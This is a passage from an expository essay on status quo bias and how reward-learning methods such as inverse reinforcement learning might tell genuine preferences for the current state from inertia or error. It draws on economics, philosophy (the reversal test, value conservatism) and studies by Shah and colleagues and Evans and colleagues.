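Random defaults avoid this problem. If a firm assigned each new employee's default fund by lottery, the people with default A and those with default B would have the same tastes on average, and any difference in what they later held would come from the default. To learn why people keep their default, the firm would also have to vary something else, such as the length of the form or the amount of money at stake. People who stay because of the form should be more likely to switch when it is shorter, while people who never open the letter should respond to neither change.

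### Repeat purchases in a supermarket

Supermarkets are a useful contrast to pensions because they have no defaults. A shopper has to pick up the same brand of margarine to buy it again, so shoppers are less likely than pension savers to repeat a choice because they didn't notice there was a decision to make.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested whether buying a brand makes people more likely to buy it again. They found this effect in purchases of both margarine and refrigerated orange juice. It remained when their model allowed tastes to vary across households in very flexible ways, and it wasn't due to tastes that drift over time. At least part of the repeat buying is therefore genuine state dependence.

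The usual model gives each brand *j* a value for a particular household:

$$u_j = \beta_j - \alpha\,p_j + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ is the last brand bought}\} + \varepsilon_j$$

Here *β* is the household's lasting taste for the brand, *p* is the price, *α* is the household's sensitivity to price, and *γ* is a bonus for the brand it bought last. *ε* is a random influence that changes with each purchase. With two brands at equal prices, *γ* is the same quantity as *k* in the two-fund example. Dividing *γ* by *α* gives the price cut that a rival brand would need to cancel the bonus.

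Temporary discounts help to identify *γ* in much the same way as a swapped default. A discount gets some households to buy B for a reason unrelated to their lasting tastes. If they are still more likely than before to buy B after the price goes back up, the earlier purchase seems to be the cause. The model assumes that the discount didn't change anything else, such as how much margarine is left in the fridge.

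Another, less obvious difficulty is that nobody observes a household's first purchase. When the data begin, the household is already loyal to some brand, probably one it likes. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, examined two common shortcuts. Some researchers take the initial loyalty as given and unrelated to taste. They mistake repetition that comes from taste for loyalty, so their estimates of *γ* are too high. Others assume that households start with no loyalty, and their estimates are too low because they mistake repetition that comes from loyalty for taste.

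The errors are large. In two sets of margarine purchases, one covering two and a half years and the other six, Simonov and colleagues found that the shortcuts put the estimate wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5. They conclude that the 2010 study, which three of them wrote, had understated brand loyalty by more than half. (Their introduction says that the 2010 study took initial loyalty as given, while their description of the model says that it assumed no initial loyalty. Only the latter fits an underestimate.)

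Their own method treats the starting loyalty as unknown and estimates it along with everything else. It assumes that the market has settled into a steady pattern, which is plausible for margarine but less so for a new product. The shortcuts are useful as a quick check because one tends to overestimate *γ* and the other to underestimate it. In simulations without state dependence, both gave estimates of zero. With the real margarine data, both gave positive estimates, so the choice of shortcut changes the estimated size of the effect but not the conclusion that it exists.

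Dubé and colleagues also tested three explanations for why shoppers repeat a purchase. Shoppers might be loyal, meaning that buying or eating the product has changed what they prefer. They might find it tiresome to search the shelf each time, or they might know more about the quality of products they have already tried. The data were consistent with loyalty but not with the other two explanations.

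This is more than most studies of inertia establish, but "loyalty" could still mean either that the shopper enjoys the margarine more for having eaten it before or only that the shopper feels some discomfort at changing brands. Both would give the same *γ*, and both should persist when the shopper changes stores, unlike a habit of reaching for the same spot on a shelf.

### A constant for the current option

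In a stated-choice questionnaire, researchers write hypothetical options described by a few attributes, such as price and risk, and ask people to choose between them. They then estimate how much each attribute matters, along with a constant added to the value of whichever option the question describes as current. This constant measures the status quo effect.

A choice model's constant for the current option measures the status quo effect best when the study rotates which option is current. In some surveys, the current option is always the respondent's real situation, and the others are invented. The constant then includes everything about the real situation that the survey left out. For example, if a survey described a lecturer's pension only by its fees and past returns, a good relationship with the scheme's adviser would be counted as a status quo effect.

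Pilli and Nallur's chatbot experiment did rotate the current option, so the constant for their budget question can be worked out from the percentages they report. With two options, it is half the difference in log-odds between the two versions:

| Preceding task | Chose 60–40 when current | Chose 60–40 when the other was current | Gap in points | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39% | 10% | 29 | 0.87 |
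| Demanding | 54% | 17% | 37 | 0.87 |

The effect seems to grow after a demanding task when measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, the general popularity of the 60–40 division changed instead. A system that copied the 37-point gap into its model of tired people would be correcting for an increase that may not exist. With about 40 people in each condition, though, each *k* has a margin of error of more than 0.5 either way, so the close match is partly luck.

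Log-odds measure an effect relative to the randomness in people's choices. If people choose twice as erratically, every coefficient halves, including *k*, even if the pull of the current option is the same as before. Dividing *k* by the price coefficient converts it into money and avoids this problem, because both coefficients shrink by the same proportion. This conversion isn't possible for the budget question, which has no price.

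Careful wording, as in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, can rule out switching costs and inattention, but not a preference for continuity or trust in whoever made the current arrangement. The method also assumes that people's answers to hypothetical questions match the choices they would make in real life.

### The same model in economics and machine learning

The supermarket model looks only one purchase ahead. For choices whose consequences last, such as health plans, economists use dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person weighs the future as well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare these models with IRL and find that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In both, the chance of taking action *a* in state *s* is

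$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,E[V(s') \mid s,a]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *β* is now the weight on the next period, and *σ* sets how random the choices look. *V(s')* is the value of arriving in the next state, averaged over the randomness in later choices:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

This is noisy rationality with *α* = 1/*σ*. To include a status quo effect, the analyst makes the current option part of the state and lets the reward for each action depend on that option.

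Economists and IRL researchers explain the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists usually assume that people always choose what is best for them, but have reasons that the analyst can't see. In maximum entropy IRL, the most common form, the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang proves that when the hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution and the bonus has the matching size, the two accounts imply the same behaviour in every state, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart.

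Rawat and Rust describe two further readings of the randomness in people's choices. In an early Bayesian version of IRL, the randomness is error. In work by the economists Matějka and McKay, it arises because information takes effort to acquire and people sensibly stop before learning everything. For a single choice, all four readings can lead to the same formula. When 27% of people with fund A move to B, those people may have had private reasons, been mistaken, or stopped reading early. Analysts therefore have trouble separating error from preference even in the part of behaviour that both fields treat as noise.

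### What each field has to assume

Both fields also face the identification problem, which Rawat and Rust explain by counting. Suppose the state is the fund a person holds, A or B, and the action is the fund they choose next. The analyst can estimate two numbers from behaviour, the chance of choosing A from each state, but the reward function has four values, one for each combination of state and action. The analyst therefore needs another source for two of the four values, even after learning how people plan, how much people care about the future and what people expect to happen.

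Economists often fill the gap by fixing the reward of one action in each state. With a status quo, an obvious choice is to set the reward for keeping the current fund to zero. For a person who ignores the future, the earlier percentages of 73% and 12% would then give a reward of −1 for moving from A to B and −2 for moving from B to A. The model would fit perfectly, but it would assume that keeping A is exactly as good as keeping B, and a pension adviser wants to find out whether that is true. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one gives the wrong rewards but fits the data just as well.

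It can also give wrong predictions. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities always works as a reward function. If *σ* is 1 and *r(s,a)* = log *π(a|s)*, the formula for *V* gives log 1 = 0 in every state, so the future never affects the choice and the model reproduces the behaviour exactly. Suppose the scheme then announces that it will move everyone back to fund B each January. Someone who finds switching a nuisance might have switched once to have A for years, but might not switch to have A for only a few months. The logarithmic reward function predicts no change in behaviour, because it gives every future state a value of zero.

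IRL researchers more often choose among the possible rewards by a general principle or by limiting what the reward can depend on. One influential method, adversarial IRL, can recover the reward up to a constant if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. Limiting the reward to the state would rule out a status quo effect in the pension example. If the reward depended only on the fund currently held, choosing A would lead to the same future from either fund, so people would choose A equally often whichever fund they held. No reward the method learned could reproduce the 73% and 12%.

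Economists and IRL researchers accept different assumptions partly because economists mostly want to predict what would happen under a new policy and whether people would be better off, while IRL researchers mostly want to train a machine to behave well. Some predictions are reliable even when the reward is uncertain. For example, a firm that has already tried both defaults can forecast how many employees would hold A under each without knowing why they choose it.

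The estimate depends as much on assumptions about beliefs as on assumptions about rewards. Most of these models assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Suppose the lecturer thinks that changing her split would take a weekend of paperwork, when it takes five minutes. A model with rational expectations would assume she knows it takes five minutes and attribute her inaction to a strong dislike of switching. Observing her in a second setting may not help if she has the same false belief there.

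Researchers can infer people's beliefs from their choices when the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. There is no comparable agreed objective for pension savers.

Rawat and Rust describe how Hoiles and colleagues build inattention into IRL by modeling people as choosing how much attention to pay, at a cost, before they act. The method tests whether a set of choices fits this model and estimates both the reward and the cost of attention. It still assumes that people pay the right amount of attention given the cost, so it treats someone who never opens a letter as having judged it not worth reading. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on the wider problem of learning rewards from people who fall short of the best choice,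 including on whether they do so because they can't work out what is best or because they have false beliefs.

### What a measured switching cost means

The employees in the invented firm behaved as if leaving their plan cost them $1,500 a year. Many stayed in A when B was $1,000 cheaper. Whether moving them to B would make them better off depends on what the $1,500 consists of.

If employees stay in their health plan because finding new doctors is a real burden, moving them to another plan would save them $1,000 and cost them $1,500. If they stay because they never read the notice about premiums, moving them would save the same $1,000 and cost them almost nothing. If they overestimated the paperwork, the firm could tell them how long the form takes and let them decide. A better study could distinguish these causes, for example by sending reminders to some employees and a shorter form to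 others.

Knowing the cause of inertia would help show whether it reflects a preference, but wouldn't settle the question. An employee who ignored the notice may have been careless, or may prefer to deal with fewer notices. Handel describes policies that reduce inertia as nudging people "toward better decisions", and finds that these improved individual choices make adverse selection substantially worse. Adverse selection occurs when generous plans attract people who expect high medical costs, which pushes up the price of those plans. His data show how strongly people stuck to their plans, but calling a switch an improvement also requires judging that at least some of what kept them there was not something they valued.

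## When is a lean towards the present state a genuine preference?

The employees who passed up $1,000 a year by staying in their old health plan may have been right to stay. A well-informed person can have several good reasons for leaving things as they are. These reasons belong in different parts of a reward function, and a learner that puts one in the wrong part will give bad advice later.

### Costs of change

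A preference for the present state can be genuine when switching has a one-off cost, even if the alternative is better. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, mostly criticize status quo bias in ethics, but they accept that the United States may be right not to adopt the metric system. Although few people doubt that metric units are better, the changeover could cost more than it gained.

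Suppose fund B is worth 0.5 units a year more than fund A, and switching from A to B has a one-time cost of 1.5 units. The gains cover the cost after three years, so someone with twenty years left to save should switch, but someone who retires in two years should not. The right reward function adds 0.5 for each year in B and subtracts 1.5 for the switch. If the learner instead treats the 1.5 as a yearly advantage of A, it will never recommend B to anyone who holds A.

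Behaviour gives some evidence of whether a person stays with an option because of the cost of moving. A one-off cost should matter less the longer she expects to keep the new option. If a far-sighted saver with thirty years ahead of her still stays in A, the cost of moving probably isn't the reason.

The effort of comparing options is a special case, because an assistant may be able to do the comparing for the person. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, says that he always cycles to a given place by the same route. There may be a shorter or more pleasant one, but working it out every time would be tiresome. The habit is sensible for him, but an assistant that can compare routes in a second should treat it as evidence that he dislikes planning routes, and as only weak evidence of which route he prefers.

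### The risk of the unknown

Nebel has only ever owned Apple computers. Another make might be better in some ways and worse in others, and since he is more than satisfied with Apple, he prefers the safe option. A reward function can represent this without a bonus for the current option if it assigns more value to a sure, middling result than to an even chance of something better or worse. Someone with this preference would also avoid the uncertain option when neither option was current, which a status quo bonus wouldn't predict.

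Bostrom and Ord add that an uncertain change may also turn out better than expected, so uncertainty favours staying only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

Trying something new also has a benefit that staying lacks: what a person learns from it can improve later choices. Even so, *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) proves that a perfectly rational learner may stop experimenting before they know which option is better.

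In De Lara's model, a walker returns to camp every day and can either cross a patch of grass or make a long detour. The detour has a known payoff, and crossing has a higher one if there is no snake in the grass and a lower one if there is. The walker doesn't know how often there is a snake and can learn this only by crossing. She starts with a prior belief about the probability, updates it by Bayes' rule after each crossing, and maximises her total expected payoff, giving later payoffs somewhat less weight.

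The best strategy uses the Gittins index, which measures what crossing is worth to her, including the value of what she would learn. She crosses as long as the index is higher than the payoff of the detour. De Lara's Proposition 5 states that she changes her behaviour at most once. She may cross for a while and then start avoiding the grass, but once she avoids it she never crosses again, because the detour gives her no new evidence about snakes that could change her decision. A safe crossing can't lower the index, so she stops only after meeting a snake.

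The walker does everything right and can still end up with the wrong habit. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, meeting a snake is worth −9 and the detour is worth 0. Crossing pays on average if the chance of a snake is below

$$p_c = \frac{U_{\text{safe}} - U_{\text{detour}}}{U_{\text{safe}} - U_{\text{snake}}} = \frac{1 - 0}{1 + 9} = 0.1$$

If the true chance is 5%, someone who knew this would cross every day and gain 0.5 on average. A walker who has bad luck early on may stop crossing, and De Lara proves that the walker's estimate at that point is at least 10%. Because she no longer crosses, she never learns that she has overestimated the danger.

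A learner that assumed she knew the odds would infer that she dislikes the grass. The planner needs to include her false belief, and an assistant that knows the odds should tell her. Genuine preference therefore can't mean whatever a rational person does, because she behaves rationally and would still want to change course if she knew more.

It is less clear how much real inertia the model explains. The model assumes that people learn only from their own trials and that the chance of a bad outcome never changes. These assumptions fit a patient who had one bad visit to a new doctor better than they fit a saver, who can look up a stock fund's performance without owning it. They also don't fit the questionnaire experiments well, since the students had no earlier trials to learn from. De Lara suggests that natural selection may have favoured people who behave like the walker, but this is an interpretation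 of the mathematics that the model doesn't test.

### Attachment to what exists

In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers rewarded students for filling in a questionnaire, giving one group a decorated mug and another a large bar of Swiss chocolate. All the students could then trade their reward for the other by raising a card. Since chance decided who got what, about half should have preferred the other reward, but roughly 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord concede that this need not be an error, because the students may have become attached to their reward and responded sensibly to that attachment.

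In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) goes further and defends the attitude as a principle. He argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and neither reason is just a matter of how much value the thing contains. He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given.

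Nebel illustrates the principle with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. However good the new children are, Job has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. The principle isn't absolute, and its defenders can disagree about how much weight to give it.

A reward function that only counts kinds of things can't represent a preference for keeping particular ones, because a household with ten children scores the same before and after a child is replaced. The function has to record which particular things exist, and it matters when the record starts. If the reward included a bonus for whatever exists at the time, an assistant could replace something its owner loved and collect the full bonus again from the next day on. The bonus has to apply only to things that were there when the assistant arrived, or the assistant has to pay a penalty for destroying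 them.

Attachment could also make a person prefer A when they have A and B when they have B. Nebel, following the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, explains that this is not a contradiction, because the person has a separate set of preferences for each starting point and never prefers A to B and B to A at the same time. If we read the two-fund example this way, the status quo effect *k* is part of the reward.

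This reading fits pensions poorly, though. Nebel doubts that the principle justifies loyalty to the original Coke recipe unless people regard the drink as part of their culture, because a soft drink isn't valuable for its own sake. The case for a bond fund is even weaker. Attachment might account for all of *k* when someone stays in a family home but none of it when the same person keeps her bond fund.

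People also become attached to bad circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen wrote of beggars without hope and of dominated housewives who adjust their wishes to what they can get. To deal with such cases, the philosopher Dale Dorsey proposed that whether one outcome is better for a person can't depend on which is more likely to happen. If he is right, preferring an outcome only because it is current or expected is not evidence of what is good for the person.

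Nebel replies that Dorsey's principle is too broad, because it would also rule out ordinary switching costs, which depend on where a person starts. He would rather say that domination gives people reasons to want to be free of it, whatever they have come to prefer. For a learner, that judgement would be another normative assumption.

### A world people have already arranged

The present state can also be evidence of what people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. If Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and the vase is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to break it. The robot can learn this even if she forgets to mention the vase.

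Their method is a form of IRL that needs only a single state, the one the robot finds on arrival. For each candidate reward function *R*, it considers the ways Alice could have acted over a fixed number of past steps. It weights each history by how likely a noisy-rational person with that reward would be to produce it, and adds up those that end in the state *s*₀ that the robot found:

$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid R)$$

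The method then looks for the reward function that makes this probability high, given a prior over reward functions. The robot acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward for its assigned task.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated worlds. In each, the assigned task left out something Alice cared about, except in an easier version of the battery world.

| What the robot found | What the method inferred | What the robot did |
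|---|---|---|
| An intact vase near Alice's route | Broken vases are bad | Walked round the vase |
| A toy train moving along its track | A broken train is bad, and its position doesn't matter | Avoided the train |
| Two apples in a basket that had been empty | Apples in baskets are good | Picked more apples |
| A running train, and one of two batteries used up | A running train is good, and batteries are bad | Put the last battery in the train |
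| An intact vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

The experiments compared the new method with two simpler ways of protecting the status quo. A robot penalized for any change immediately broke the moving train to keep it in the same place. A robot penalized for making states unreachable left the train alone. Neither robot picked apples or kept the train running when its task didn't mention the train, but both spared the distant vase. The new method also spared that vase when Alice's starting point was unknown, because some of her possible routes then went past it.

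This approach rewards features that people seem to have worked to create or protect, and gives an option no reward just for being current. Shah and colleagues point out that it misses things people value but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air.

The approach can also infer approval from neglect. It assumes that Alice knew how her world worked and would probably have changed what she disliked. If she has spent a year meaning to repair a cracked window, the method will infer that she doesn't mind the crack. Shah and colleagues note that the inferred reward is very likely to be highest for the state the robot found, so a robot that followed this reward alone would tend to do nothing.

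A small version of the mistake appeared in the battery world. When the method wasn't given the starting state, it included some histories in which the train started with very little charge and stopped, although Alice could have given it a battery earlier. The method therefore assigned a slight positive value to the train losing charge, but the robot still delivered the battery.

The method's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. When the assumed time was much too long, two apples in a hundred steps counted as evidence that she didn't care much about apples. The same assumption strengthened the evidence that she cared about the vase.

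A long unchanged record is fragile evidence of approval, as the lecturer's case shows. Under noisy rationality, her twelve years raised the odds that she likes her split by a factor of more than 160,000. Suppose the learner allows a 10% chance that she has never opened a letter about it. The probability of twelve unchanged years is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.73^{12} \approx 0.12 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.27^{12} \approx 0.10$$

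The first figure applies if she likes the split and the second if she dislikes it. The odds now rise by a factor of only about 1.2. The learner can't get the 10% from her unchanged record, so it needs other evidence about how often people read their letters.

### No settled ranking

The lecturer may never have decided how to weigh growth against safety. If so, she keeps her split neither because she prefers it nor because she fails to act on a preference for another. Economists call preferences like hers incomplete.

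In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley described people who can't settle on one set of probabilities. They prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every set they consider plausible. If the ranking depends on the set, they have no preference. Bewley added an inertia assumption, that people then keep what they have.

In a related choice model that Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok published in 2005, a person judges options by several criteria. Suppose the lecturer's current fund scores 5 for growth and 5 for safety, a steady fund scores 6 and 6, and a bold fund scores 9 and 4. If she had no current fund, she might add up the scores and choose the bold one. Because she has one, she considers only funds that are no worse than it on any criterion and better on at least one. The bold fund is less safe, so she moves to the steady one. If the bold fund were the only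 alternative, she would keep her current fund.

Having no ranking between two funds is different from being indifferent between them. If a person holds neither fund, a small cash bonus for choosing one should lead them to pick it if they are indifferent, but may make no difference if they can't compare the two.

Staying put can be a sensible policy for people who can't compare some of their options. Suppose someone prefers A plus a £100 bonus to A alone, but can't compare either with B. They could trade A plus the bonus for B, then trade B for A alone, and end up with something they like less than what they had. Switching only to something they prefer to their current option prevents this. Nebel discusses a defence of status quo bias along these lines by the economist Michael Mandler, and notes that it relies on the policy's good effects and not on any value in existing things.

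A learner that must give every option a single number can't represent such a person, and will infer a preference for whichever fund they hold. A set of reward functions would describe them better, and an assistant could then recommend only changes that are improvements under every function in the set. Where the functions rank the options differently, it could explain the trade-off and leave the decision to the person. Economists who design formal welfare rules face the same gaps in people's preferences.

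### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to tell when a judgement in favour of the status quo is biased. Their reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees:

1. Take a change that someone thinks would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If they say yes, ask them why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
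4. If they can't give a good reason, suspect status quo bias.

The main example in "The Reversal Test" (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) is a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Some critics expect the results to be bad on balance, because people might get bored more easily, invent worse weapons or become less equal. Hardly any of these critics would want to make people less intelligent. They must therefore believe that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small step either way makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values usually has few such points, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them.

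The test suits the lecturer's pension because her split can move in either direction. An assistant could ask whether she would like 60% in stocks, and then ask the same about 40%. If she rejects both, it could ask what is good about 50%.

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways critics of enhancement might answer the challenge. Evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Change may be too burdensome, or it may be too risky. Or morality may concern only people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, and not the creation of people with better lives.

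Bostrom and Ord find none of these convincing for intelligence. For example, large brains were hard to sustain when food was scarce, but it no longer is. They accept that there is a good reason to keep the present state in other cases, such as height. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit.

### The double reversal test

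The drawbacks and risks of a change are hard to add up, and status quo bias can distort a person's estimate of them. Bostrom and Ord therefore propose a second test for people who reject a change in either direction.

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the harm. Most people would use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put poison in the water to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, they argue, there is a strong case for the therapy even if the water had never been poisoned.

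The general procedure has two questions. First, if an outside cause pushed the quantity one way, would it be good to make an opposing change to keep it where it is? Second, when the outside cause goes away, would it be good to undo that opposing change? Someone who answers yes and then no has, on the face of it, a reason to make the opposing change even without the outside cause.

Suppose a rule change is about to lower the lecturer's share of stocks from 50% to 40%, and she would buy more to stay at 50%. Later the rule lapses, and her share will rise to 60% unless she sells. If she would sell, she seems to care about the equal split itself. If she would let the share rise, Bostrom and Ord's argument gives her a reason to move to 60% now.

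The argument depends on her second answer, which is less informative than it looks. She would also let the share rise out of inertia, if she never got round to selling. Bostrom and Ord themselves say that the first answer preserves the current level, while the second preserves the result of not intervening. The possibility of inertia hardly matters in the poison story, since nobody needs it to explain why people wouldn't poison their own water. It matters a good deal in the pension case, so the assistant should ask her to decide and not just wait to see what she does.

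### Objections and replies

Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test needs rewording and is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that inclinations such as favoring the status quo probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord's doubts about evolutionary arguments apply here too, since a tendency that helped people survive in the distant past may harm them now, as a taste for sugar does.

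Nebel objects that if people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, a change in either direction can be bad because both would damage the same thing. For example, more intelligence and less intelligence might each disrupt our existing ways of life. This answers the reversal test, but Nebel calls it only a partial rescue because the benefits of greater intelligence might still be worth the loss.

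The argument about local optima looks different once attachment counts. Let *x* be the percentage of the lecturer's savings in stocks and *x*₀ her current percentage. Suppose she values a split at

$$V(x) = -\frac{(x-70)^2}{200} - c\,|x - x_0|$$

The first term is highest at 70%. The second subtracts *c* units for each point of change. If *c* is zero, 70% is the only local optimum, and she would already be there only by coincidence. If *c* is 0.3, every starting point from 40% to 100% is a local optimum. At 50%, moving one point towards 70% adds about 0.2 through the first term but subtracts 0.3 through the second. Finding her at a local optimum is then unsurprising, and the test can't show whether *c* reflects a real burden of changing, an attachment to the present state or a mistake.

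The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that Cohen's principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. People who have the bias would find the principle attractive whether or not it was true, which is a fair reason to be cautious about the intuitions behind it. But this objection assumes that the lean towards the present state is an error, which Cohen and Nebel dispute.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) keeps the intuitions without Cohen's principle, saying that many of his cases can be explained by counting features such as historical significance as part of a thing's value. An old building may then be worth more than its better-built replacement, in which case keeping it involves no bias. The two accounts imply different reward functions for a learner. If history is what matters, the reward should depend on a thing's past, and a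 building finished last week deserves little protection. On Cohen's view, the new building deserves some protection as soon as it exists and is valuable.

Nebel also asks whether anyone can call a lean towards the present state irrational without relying on a view about what is valuable. On many theories of rational choice, a person's reasons come only from their own preferences, perhaps after correcting for missing information. But people often show the status quo effect when they know the relevant facts about every option, so more information needn't remove it.

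Another objection to the lean is that it is arbitrary. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost and with no extra accidents. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side. Nebel agrees that being the status quo isn't a reason in itself, but argues that this is a claim about what counts in favour of an option. Someone who thinks all reasons come from preferences can't use that claim to show that the lean is arbitrary.

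In reward learning, the person's own preferences are usually the only standard. By that standard, *k* is an error only if the person would reject it on reflection. An engineer who subtracts *k* without asking adds their own standard.

### Who has to give the reasons

Both tests shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the present state. The reversal test assumes that the present level has no special claim. The double reversal test assumes that two routes to the same level of intelligence are equally good if their consequences are, and Bostrom and Ord expressly set aside moral limits on how people may bring about a result. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

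Under Cohen's principle, anyone who wants to replace a valuable thing bears some of the burden of showing that the gain justifies the loss. Nebel accepts this but warns that people may give the principle too much weight or use it as an excuse, especially where the status quo is unjust.

The choice between these starting points affects what an assistant does when the lecturer can't explain why she likes an equal split. Under the reversal test, her lack of an explanation is a reason to suspect bias. But people often can't explain their attachments, and an assistant that treats every unexplained preference as a mistake will overrule some that are genuine. It seems reasonable to expect a reason for how someone splits a pension, since the split is a means to an income, but much less reasonable to expect one for staying in a family home.

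## Can a system learn a person's bias along with their reward?

If the lecturer can't say why she likes an equal split, her assistant could try to learn from behaviour both what people want and how they err. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, but each needs someone to supply an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and considered it wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem later explained why no amount of behaviour would be enough to solve it.

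Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce the person's mistakes. A system meant to do better than the person needs a model of those mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". He doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

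He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is good enough. But a simple error model fails in the two-fund example, even though choosing a pension fund also looks like a narrow task, because the right advice depends on how much of the status quo effect is a mistake.

### Writing the bias down

In the most direct approach, Evans and colleagues chose two known kinds of error, gave each an adjustable strength, and estimated those strengths together with the person's preferences.

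One of the errors is a false belief, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. The other is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses appeal quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. A reward *t* days away counts for 1/(1 + *ht*) of its full value, where *h* is the strength of the bias. If *h* is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so $100 today is more attractive. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but changes their mind on day 30.

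People differ in whether they foresee temptation. In one example, Alice sets off across a small grid of streets for a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The algorithm describes each possible person by their utilities *U*, their beliefs *b*, the discounting strength *h*, the noise level *α* and their type *Y*, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Before it sees any behaviour, it treats all values within set limits as equally likely. It then updates all of them together by Bayes' rule:

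$$P(U, b, h, \alpha, Y \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid U, b, h, \alpha, Y)\;P(U, b, h, \alpha, Y)$$

The result is a set of complete explanations, each with a probability. If Alice knows which restaurants are open, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the shop.

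In another example, an agent ends up at the doughnut shop on two trips and takes the long way round to the café on a third. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The new model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, because it can attribute the doughnut trips to temptation.

These agents have no true preferences to check the model's answers against, so Evans and colleagues compared those answers with people's judgments. They told 120 people that the agent knew the restaurants and had previously shown a preference for the café. These people found temptation the most plausible explanation for both Alice's path and Beth's. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. Their three most common kinds were also the three the model rated highest.

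The match was weaker for the three trips. Of 50 judges, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 59%. But guessing could easily have produced a 27 to 23 split.

Even a close match would show only that the model's explanations of simple stories resemble people's. Evans and colleagues recognise this and say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for future work.

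### Where a status quo term would go

Their method could easily take in a status quo effect. The engineer would add a term to the noisy-rational formula:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\,\alpha\,EU(s,a)\;+\;k\,\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ keeps the current option}\}}$$

With *α* set to 1 and choices observed under both defaults, the algorithm would recover the earlier values for the two funds, −0.5 for the advantage of A and 1.5 for *k*. The assistant would then advise everyone to hold B.

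The assistant gives this advice because the engineer put *k* outside the expected value, and so treated it as a mistake before seeing any data. If the engineer had instead added a bonus *c* to the utility of keeping the current option, the model would fit these choices equally well, but the assistant would advise people who have A to keep it.

If the model includes both terms, the choices determine only that *c* + *k* = 1.5. Suppose *c* and *k* each start out equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3. After any amount of data, *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5. People with A should keep it if *c* is above 0.5, which has a probability of two thirds. If the engineer had capped *c* at 0.6, the same data would have given a probability of one sixth, so the difference comes entirely from the limits the engineer chose.

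Evans and colleagues can tell temptation from genuine preference because they restrict what utility can depend on. In their model, a restaurant has the same utility however the agent got there. Alice might enjoy walking towards a café before eating a doughnut, but the model excludes that possibility.

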